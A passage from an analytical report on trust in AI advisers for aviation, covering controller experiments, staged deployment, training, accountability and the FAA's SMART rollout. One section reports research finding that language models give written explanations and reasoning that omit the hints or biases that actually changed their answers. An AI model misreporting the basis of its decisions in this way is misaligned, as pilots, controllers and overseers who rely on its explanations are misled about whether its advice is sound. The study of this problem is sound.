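A later SESAR project, MAHALO, studied conformance together with transparency, meaning how much the system reveals about the basis for its advice. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* presents the two as a grid. In its ideal case, which it describes as AI "doing the right thing", the advice matches the controller's style and comes with reasons she understands. That wording implies that the controller's preferred solution is right, although she also makes mistakes.

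Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe MAHALO's experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, two of whom they excluded because of faulty data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn for each conflict. Their 18 short runs covered every combination of three kinds of advice and three displays:

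- The advice followed the controller's own pattern, the group's pattern or an optimising algorithm that ignored both.
- The display showed the proposed heading alone, added a diagram of headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, or added both the diagram and a written explanation that included the intended separation.

Personal advice did not consistently do best. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario and least with it in one Swedish scenario. In the Italian scenario, the optimised advice was to act early and aim for a separation of 6.6 nautical miles, while in the Swedish one it was to act late and aim for 10.5. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they based the personal advice on patterns in that controller's earlier solutions.

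Transparency had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to respond less favourably when the display revealed more. Westin and colleagues suggest that seeing the intended separation made it easier for controllers to notice when it differed from the margin they preferred. Those whose margins were furthest from the optimised advice generally liked the advice less as they learned more about it.

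A fall in acceptance may therefore mean that an explanation is helping controllers recognise unsound advice. This experiment can't show whether it did, because it measured acceptance, agreement, understanding and workload, but not whether controllers followed sound advice and rejected unsound advice.

ARTIMATION, another SESAR project, compared three ways of presenting solutions from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and combines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) tested the three presentations on 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a solution for up to a minute, then drew their own.

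The "black box" display showed the recommended paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between aircraft. A heat map added green areas where aircraft could safely fly and red areas where they would conflict. A storyboard showed the solution unfolding over time, a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller acted late.

All 11 experienced controllers preferred the black box, mainly because it was clear and quick to use. Participants overall also reported understanding the AI's solution better with the black box than with the storyboard. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Controllers worried that the heat map hid important information on the radar screen and that studying the storyboard could distract them from other traffic.

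The black box hid how the algorithm searched for a solution but showed controllers the paths and distances they needed to check the result, so the finding does not mean that they prefer to know nothing.

Students trusted the AI's advice more than the experienced controllers did, and they more often doubted their own solutions when it disagreed. The people most receptive to an explanation may also be the least able to find its faults. Like MAHALO, the experiment did not test how well participants could tell good advice from bad.

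### When controllers want an explanation

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers to imagine that an AI had proposed a solution to a conflict during peak traffic. The controllers then discussed 11 reasons for wanting an explanation. All eight needed one for writing reports, and seven needed one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. But they ranked these two reasons among the least important goals for their work, and ranked checking safety highest. With only eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant.

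Seven of the eight needed no explanation when they already agreed with the AI. Five also thought explanations unnecessary when they doubted the system, and one of them pointed out that someone who distrusts an AI will probably distrust its explanation too. This suggests that explanations don't reliably win over sceptics.

For live traffic, controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant aircraft or show a few keywords. This would reduce clutter, but a controller who agrees with a bad proposal has little reason to press it, like the pilots who received wrong advice about flaps. The adviser should therefore show warnings about its limits automatically, even if it gives longer explanations only on request.

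The most recent study shows how a simple display can expose poor decisions. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports preliminary sessions in which controllers watched two software agents manage simulated traffic and commented aloud. The display marked the aircraft that influenced each decision. For one agent, Falcon, it also showed the planned paths.

The other agent, Hawk, treated a faster aircraft as a threat to one ahead of it. Controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They also noticed that Hawk kept giving an aircraft headings when the aircraft could have resumed its own navigation. Their trust fell as they saw Hawk repeat mistakes. Falcon's complete plans were useful but took more effort to interpret.

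The result is promising because the display gave controllers specific grounds for criticism. However, the sessions had no comparison group without the display, so some controllers might have noticed the same problems anyway. Hawk follows rules and Falcon uses optimisation, so software can identify the relevant aircraft directly from their calculations. With a neural network, the software would have to estimate which aircraft influenced the answer, and the estimate might be wrong.

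### The case against explanations

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answers whether or not the answers are correct. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI.

The same effect could be harmful in air traffic control. In the earlier example, controller B followed 80 of 90 sound proposals and two of ten unsound ones. Suppose persuasive explanations lead her to follow 86 of the sound proposals and five of the unsound ones.

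| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted, of 100 | 82 | 91 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 88 | 91 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.06 | 1.70 |
| Total penalty | 110 | 254 |

Acceptance and accuracy both improve, but she has become worse at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, and her penalty more than doubles.

Defenders of explanations can reply that the content matters. Fennedy and colleagues recommend contrastive explanations, which tell the controller why the AI didn't choose the solution she had in mind. Displays could also present evidence against a proposal or state the assumption it depends on. For example, the adviser could show that two aircraft will pass 5.4 miles apart "if neither turns to avoid weather". Near a storm, that condition would show the controller the likely source of error.

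*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes maze-solving experiments with 731 people. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer sufficiently easier to verify.

On the earlier timings, a controller takes 28 seconds to read a proposal and check it thoroughly, three more than she takes to solve the conflict by hand. If a display of predicted distances cuts the check from 20 seconds to 5, the total falls to 13. If she instead has to spend ten seconds reading an explanation that doesn't shorten the check, the total rises to 38, and she would do better to ignore the adviser.

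Designers can also require people to think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by asking them for their own decision first. Such measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. User preference is therefore a poor way to choose between displays. In live traffic, a forced delay could be dangerous, so the method suits training or planning better than resolving a conflict two minutes away.

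### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the answer, but a model can write a plausible one that leaves out the deciding factor.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In one test, they gave models worked examples in which the correct choice was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

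Models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar problem, because that reasoning can omit something that changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current products, but the same test would work on any model.

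Suppose a pilot asks a cockpit assistant, "I'm thinking of Hanover. Where should we divert?" The assistant recommends Hanover and cites its long runway and light winds. Both facts may be correct, but the assistant might have chosen Hanover because the pilot mentioned it. It might also have ignored the other aircraft heading there. A pilot who confirms the runway and the wind would become more confident without having checked for either problem.

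A developer can test for this by asking the same question with and without the pilot's suggestion. If the recommendation often changes but the explanation rarely mentions the suggestion, users should not treat the explanation as an account of how the model decided. Passing the test would rule out only the influences the developer tested.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it contains facts that the pilot can verify. A safer assistant would take runway lengths, weather and fuel figures from conventional software, with the source and time of each. That software should also keep its own list of the data supplied to the model and warn the pilot when something is missing, such as arriving traffic. A warning written by the model could be as unreliable as its recommendation.

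*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* warns that using an advanced language model can feel like talking to a person, although the model has no human understanding of the situation. This adds to the FAA's concern that pilots will expect a machine to give the same warning signs a person would.

For now, these findings support using language models to find and summarise material that a pilot or controller can check, especially before or after a flight. The models are a poor basis for urgent decisions when their own explanations are the only evidence that their advice is sound.

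### Which displays improved judgement

In these aviation experiments, only the updated confidence display improved people's use of advice in a controlled comparison.

| Display | Trust or acceptance | Telling good advice from bad |
|---|---|---|
| Updated confidence (McGuirl and Sarter) | More precise estimates of the aid's accuracy | Fewer stalls, and more corrections of a failed first response |
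| Controller's own solutions (MUFASA) | Higher acceptance in the main experiment | Not measured |
| Personal advice (MAHALO) | Higher agreement in some scenarios, lower in others | Not measured |
| Diagram and written reasons (MAHALO) | No significant overall effect | Not measured |
| Heat map and storyboard (ARTIMATION) | No significant effect on trust; less acceptable to experienced controllers | Not measured |
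| Relevant aircraft and plans (Project Bluebird) | Trust fell as mistakes recurred | Controllers identified poor decisions, but there was no comparison group |

Matching the controller's own solutions is the only one of these designs that clearly raised acceptance without any evidence of better judgement.

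## Bringing a system into service through trials, training and accountability

An experiment with a display lasts hours or days, but controllers may work with an AI adviser for years. An air traffic provider can find out how controllers work with the adviser over that time only by putting it into service. Doing this gradually makes sense because the provider can learn about the adviser while the adviser's mistakes can still do little harm.

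### Giving a system authority in stages

The table sets out a cautious order for the conflict-resolution adviser.

| Stage | What the adviser does | Evidence needed before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Runs on live traffic data, but controllers don't see its proposals | Share of sound proposals in each important condition |
| Simulator trials | Advises controllers on simulated traffic, with some planted errors | Share of unsound proposals that controllers catch |
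| Limited use | Advises on live traffic in a few sectors, at quiet times and away from storms | Proposals followed and rejected, workload, and every unsound proposal that a controller followed |
| Wider use | Advises in more sectors and harder conditions | The same figures for each new sector and condition |
| Greater authority | Sends instructions itself, while a controller can override them | Rate of unsound proposals before any human check, and how often controllers override in time |

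Shadow operation is safe, but its results take some work to interpret. Suppose the adviser would have turned the northern aircraft, but the controller descends the southern one. Reviewers can't see from the real traffic what the turn would have led to, so they have to simulate it. The further ahead they simulate, the more their assessment depends on the simulator.

How long shadow operation should last is also hard to decide. One sector produces 1,000 proposals in about four days. About 100 of them should come from conflicts near storms, but in a calm week none would. A provider should therefore continue until it has enough cases in each condition, which could take most of a year for seasonal weather.

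Before each stage begins, the provider should also write down which results would send the adviser back to the previous stage, because managers have a strong reason to explain away bad results after a public launch.

Giving an adviser more authority needs particular care, because a good safety record in advisory use depends on both the adviser and the controllers who check its proposals. Suppose the adviser makes 100,000 proposals, of which 2,000 are unsound. Controllers catch 99% of the unsound proposals and follow the other 20, and one in 20 of those followed leads to a loss of separation. The record then shows one loss of separation. If the adviser had sent every instruction itself and nobody had intervened, there would have been about 100. Anyone deciding whether to extend its authority needs to examine the 1,980 unsound proposals that controllers stopped.

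### Testing Project Bluebird's agents like trainees

Project Bluebird, the British research partnership, has so far published only simulator trials. According to Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, the project aims to show that AI agents can reach progressively higher levels of competence in managing aircraft. It has asked controllers to comment on the agents Hawk and Falcon. It has also tested agents on the simulator exercises that British trainees take, and expert instructors assessed the results.

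This is a much better test than the simplified traffic problems common in academic research, because instructors notice faults that a count of conflicts leaves out, such as an untidy plan or a needless instruction. But a pass is weaker evidence about an agent than about a trainee. Instructors have seen many trainees pass and go on to work safely, so they know roughly what a pass predicts, but they have no such experience with agents. A trainee who handles twenty exercises well will probably also cope with a garbled radio call, but an agent with the same results might fail in a situation that no person would find difficult.

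*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes two ways of using such agents. In one, the agent recommends actions and the controller accepts or rejects them, as with the adviser. In the other, the agent controls the sector while the controller supervises and steps in when an action seems inappropriate. The exercises provide more evidence about the first use than the second, because a supervisor's main task is to notice the agent's errors in time, and assessing that requires testing the supervisor.

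### F-16 pilots and the ground-collision system

The best field evidence on trust in a system with real authority comes from fighter pilots. In 2014, the US Air Force began fielding Auto-GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, on the F-16. Its logic is conventional, but pilots had to accept that a computer could take the controls at low altitude.

Researchers first studied the test pilots who flew with the system before squadrons received it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that these pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, an escape manoeuvre like the one they would have flown themselves, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. The designers had set similar priorities, requiring the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent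 collisions.

Ho and colleagues (2017) then interviewed operational pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, which covers the first year of the research. Pilots generally trusted the system, citing the aircraft it had already saved, but kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame its faults on hardware. They also reported that an activation did not damage their reputation, which the researchers had not expected. If activations had damaged reputations, some pilots might have wanted to switch the system off.

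A save is persuasive because it proves that the system can work, and pilots will remember it, but it doesn't show how often the system would fail to act. The interviews in the two studies were also with different groups, so they can't establish how much the saves themselves changed anyone's trust.

Ho and colleagues found that the cockpit display, which shows pilots when an automatic recovery is getting close, could change how they fly. A pilot might, for instance, use it to judge how low to go, although the designers meant the system as a last resort. In a separate survey, Lyons and colleagues (2017) found that novice pilots trusted the system about as much as experienced ones but showed more potential for complacency, a difference that matters for training and that could not be seen from the trust scores alone.

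The adviser could achieve some of this success by avoiding needless proposals, but it can't easily match the saves that everyone in a squadron hears about when Auto-GCAS rescues an aircraft. Nothing noticeable happens when a controller accepts a sound proposal, and she would probably have solved the conflict anyway.

### How British controllers learn which tools to trust

Controllers already work with imperfect software, and Procter and Rouncefield have studied how they manage it. For their 2025 paper, they observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and spoke with 12 controllers for an average of an hour each. Their 2026 paper develops the findings.

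British controllers work in watches, groups that share a shift pattern, so they come to know one another's habits. A controller may use shortcuts with an experienced colleague whose style is familiar, which gets aircraft through a sector faster. The same controller spells out intentions and works more formally with someone new. Trust in the institution provides a minimum, because the newcomer has passed the training and validation for that sector. In Lee and See's terms, trust that varies between colleagues in this way has high specificity.

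Controllers treat their tools in much the same way. One said of a conflict-detection tool that at least half of the potential conflicts it displayed were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another said that 90% of what the tool did was "spot on" but knew to be careful in some situations, having "been caught out here before". Procter and Rouncefield call these regions of higher and lower trust "trust contours". They conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful if controllers know where it is weak.

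Controllers learn a tool's limits from their own mistakes, from colleagues' stories and from understanding how the tool works. When in doubt, they compare it with other tools. According to Procter and Rouncefield, they are also trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision.

The studies are small, and they describe what controllers do without measuring how well it works. Nobody tested whether controllers distrust the tool in the same situations in which it is wrong. Different watches also use the same equipment differently, which may reflect sensible adaptation or a mistaken belief that a watch has passed on to its newcomers.

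This way of learning suits a tool that is often wrong in recognisable ways. It would work much less well with a very reliable one. In the earlier example, the most reliable version gave each controller only two unsound proposals a year, so a watch of 30 controllers would see 60. If they caught only 10% of them, as in that example, they would have six cases a year to share and wouldn't know about the other 54, which the provider would have to find by reviewing the records with software. Retraining the model could also suddenly change where it makes mistakes, so the controllers would be careful in the wrong situations.

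### Training for limits, failures and work without the system

Formal training therefore has to teach controllers what experience can't. They need to know the conditions in which the adviser does badly, and to see real examples of its unsound proposals with the evidence that would have exposed them. A controller learns more from seeing five proposals that sent aircraft towards cloud the pilots later refused to enter than from being told that the adviser is "less reliable near storms".

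Controllers also need to experience unexpected failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People whose training had included rare failures of the aid later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. This is a small laboratory study, and more thorough checking may not catch more errors, but the method is cheap for providers that already train controllers in simulators.

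Feedback matters as much as exposure. A controller who rejects a proposal at work and solves the conflict herself seldom finds out whether the proposal was sound. If reviewers tell her each month which of her rejections were right, she can learn to judge the adviser better. Without this feedback, she may become more confident in habits that nobody has tested. After a software update, the provider should repeat the affected parts of the training.

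Controllers also need regular work without the adviser to limit the loss of skill. In Britain, Procter and Rouncefield report, a controller must complete at least 14 hours of controlling a month to keep a validation. If the adviser proposes a solution to every conflict, she could meet this requirement without solving any on her own. A provider could reserve some of those hours for work with the adviser switched off. This would be safest in quiet traffic, but quiet traffic exercises the skill least, so controllers should practise handling heavy traffic and storms in the simulator. Switching the adviser off without warning halfway through a busy simulator session would be useful because controllers would experience a real failure that way.

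The rule would need reviewing for agents that run a sector under supervision, because 14 hours of watching an agent would be a poor substitute for 14 hours of controlling. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating controllers between roles, keeping them in hands-on work, and training them in the agents' methods and limits.

### Reporting errors and answering for decisions

Incident reports are normally written after something goes wrong. In the example of 100,000 proposals, there would be one report, on the single loss of separation, and none on the 1,980 unsound proposals that controllers stopped. Those stopped proposals are the provider's best information about where the adviser fails. A controller should be able to flag one with a single key press, and the system should then save the traffic, the proposal, what was on the display and the version of the model.

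People report their own mistakes only if they expect fair treatment. European law on reporting aviation incidents therefore relies on a principle called just culture, under which employers do not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training. Gross negligence and wilful violations are not protected. When staff work with an AI adviser, "in keeping with training" needs a clear meaning. If managers expect controllers to accept most proposals during busy periods, they can't fairly treat an acceptance as negligent when the proposal proves unsound.

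The controller who gives an instruction is usually the person formally responsible for it. That is reasonable when she had the time and evidence to judge the system's proposal, but in the earlier example of two airliners closing head-on from 20 miles apart, she had six seconds. Holding her responsible would protect the people who chose to show her the proposal so late. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the controller takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

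Courts have sometimes held people other than the operator responsible for an accident. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court in 2007 convicted four employees of the air navigation company Skyguide of negligent homicide. Three of them were managers, who received suspended prison sentences. The case largely concerned night staffing.

A workable way to divide responsibility for the adviser's errors is by who could have prevented them. The developer answers for the performance it stated and for weaknesses it knew about but did not disclose. The provider answers for where it used the adviser, for staffing and training, and for acting on reports. The controller answers for her judgement in cases where a trained colleague could realistically have caught the error. The parties have to agree on this division in writing before limited use begins, because after an accident each will have a reason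 to blame another.

### The FAA's SMART tool

The largest recent introduction of AI into air traffic management is in the United States, where the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence (ASI) a contract for two linked systems on 22 June 2026. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports the contract's value as $875 million over 12 years. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), one system, Flow Management Data and Services, replaces the decades-old software at the FAA's national command center. The other, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), uses the first system's data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

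SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts where demand will exceed capacity, then recommends routes and departure times that would avoid the congestion. Department officials expect it eventually to forecast conditions up to six months ahead, according to Flying.

Suppose storms are likely to close a route into Washington at five in the afternoon. At noon, SMART might recommend sending some flights farther south and delaying others at the gate. FAA specialists in Washington examine the recommendation and pass it to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The center sends it to the affected facilities, where local managers decide whether to use it.

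The individual controller therefore has less choice than the phrase "controllers retain final say" suggests. If her managers adopt the reroute, she has to handle the extra aircraft that arrive in her sector, but she keeps authority over separation. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

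This makes SMART very different from the conflict-resolution adviser, whose errors can bring two aircraft together within minutes. A poor SMART recommendation would typically waste fuel or cause delays, and people at several levels have hours to notice it. But it can still affect safety indirectly. If SMART underestimated demand and sent 18 aircraft to a sector that can handle 15, the controller would have more work and less time for each conflict. Because one plan can move dozens of flights, a single error could overload several sectors on the same afternoon.

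### A national rollout in 50 days

In June, the FAA's Steve Fulton promised a "bounded introduction" of the SMART software, limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to the Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). Broderick reported in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* that use would expand as the agency validated the process. SMART debuted on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington. It then reached the en route centers in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). On 10 November, 50 days after the debut, the FAA extended it to all 22 centers.

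The FAA has published one set of results, in which SMART helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The total savings were 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. The rerouted flights amounted to fewer than four a day, out of more than 45,000 handled daily in the United States.

These figures suggest that some recommendations were useful, but they don't measure reliability. They leave out how many recommendations SMART made, how many the specialists or local managers rejected and why, and whether the reroutes made any sector too busy. Even if all 180 reroutes had gone perfectly and were independent, the rate of bad reroutes could still be as high as one in 60 by the rule of three. The reroutes were probably not independent, since one storm can move many flights.

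A trial from late September to early November misses the summer peak of thunderstorms and most winter snow, even though SMART is supposed to help most in bad weather.

### The critics' case

On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the tool. In a letter published by Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), they said they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that front-line workers learned of the launch "mere days in advance or not at all". They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before national use. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported that House Democrats separately wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how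 the FAA had assessed the risks.

By November, the controllers' union was also complaining that the FAA had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, although its president had welcomed new technology as a "force multiplier" in April, according to Michigan Public (2026). Leaving controllers out is a missed opportunity, because they know which sectors become unmanageable first, and the British studies show how much they learn about a tool's weak spots by comparing notes.

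Another objection is how quickly the FAA introduced the tool. It was still defining important functions six days before it signed the contract, and the tool was in use 91 days after signing. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, Bianco, who spent 23 years in the FAA's air traffic organisation, contrasts such a schedule with the roughly 15 years of research, standards work and verification behind ACAS X, the newest family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. Bianco does not oppose AI in aviation, and argues that ACAS X won acceptance because its developers limited its role and verified it thoroughly.

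The comparison is useful, but SMART doesn't need 15 years of verification. An error by ACAS X could directly cause a collision, whereas SMART is a planning tool whose advice passes through three groups of people. SMART still needs evidence in proportion to its effects, which means evidence about sector workload.

The lawmakers also fear that the recommendations will burden controllers who are already overworked. There is little evidence of this in the published numbers so far. If all 22 centers carried out reroutes at the rate of the first 50 days, the national total would be about 80 a day, or fewer than four per center. But staff also have to read the recommendations they reject. If they reject nine in ten, they would be reading about 800 a day nationwide, and might start to skim them.

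### What the FAA and the builder say in reply

The FAA's main answer is that people stay in charge. Specialists validate the software's output, local facilities may decline it, and the agency says the software can't take control of an aircraft or replace controllers. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Sean Duffy answered "hell no" when asked whether AI would manage the airspace.

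This answers the fear that an AI will separate aircraft, but not the questions about testing and training. For example, Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that a conversation with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of Representative Don Beyer's worries. Beyer still joined the request for a pause a week later.

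ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, argues that the FAA is adopting "commercially proven technology". The company's Flyways software already helps airline dispatchers, who plan each flight's route and in the United States share responsibility for it with the captain. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, an early user, were sceptical at first. Bret Peyton of the airline said it took a while to convince them that Flyways was a decision aid and would not "run rogue and make weird decisions".

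Alaska's experience is encouraging because dispatchers could compare each suggestion with a route they would have planned themselves and reject it with little consequence. However, the account comes from a manager at a customer airline, and it shows that dispatchers accepted the software, not that they could spot its errors. The FAA's task is also harder. A gap in the weather may have room for four flights from one airline, but a national system making a similar choice for every airline has to estimate the gap's capacity correctly, because no one else's plan will leave a margin.

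Airlines have mostly supported SMART. Their trade association praised it when the FAA awarded the contract, and the heads of Delta and American have backed it. But BigGo Finance reports that airlines had warned an abrupt transition could cause unnecessary cancellations.

### The November ground stop

*FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight Ground Stop* (Blake, 2026) reports that, three days after the national expansion, an outage led to a ground stop that delayed about 4,000 flights. Duffy and ASI denied that SMART was involved and blamed overloaded switches in a communications network run by another contractor, L3Harris. Blake also reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said investigators were still checking whether the AI had contributed.

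The timing by itself is weak evidence against SMART, and overloaded switches are a plausible cause unrelated to AI advice. It is still worth checking whether the new system added traffic to that network, because a planning tool can cause trouble through equipment it shares with other systems even if every recommendation is sound.

### Where SMART stands among the stages

The best argument for the way the FAA has introduced SMART is that the tool has had little authority throughout. It gives advice that several groups of people can reject, and nobody has proposed letting it separate aircraft. A planning tool like this could reasonably move through the stages faster than the conflict-resolution adviser.

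The evidence for each move is much thinner. The FAA has not published results from shadow operation or from simulator trials with traffic managers. Airlines' use of Flyways can only partly substitute for those results, since it involved different users and a smaller problem. The start in Washington was a proper limited stage, with a set region and evaluation period. But national use began 40 days before a 90-day evaluation would have ended, and the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 24 November that House Democrats were again asking for details of testing, training and oversight.

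None of this shows that SMART is unsafe, and the FAA may have done tests it hasn't released. Its air traffic organisation has a safety management system, and the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) covers how to report safety problems and measure safety performance. But a traffic manager in Denver or Seattle who received her first SMART recommendation in November had little published evidence to judge it by. The FAA could change that by publishing the number of recommendations, the share rejected at each level and why, and how often sectors exceeded their limits on days of similar weather with and without SMART reroutes.
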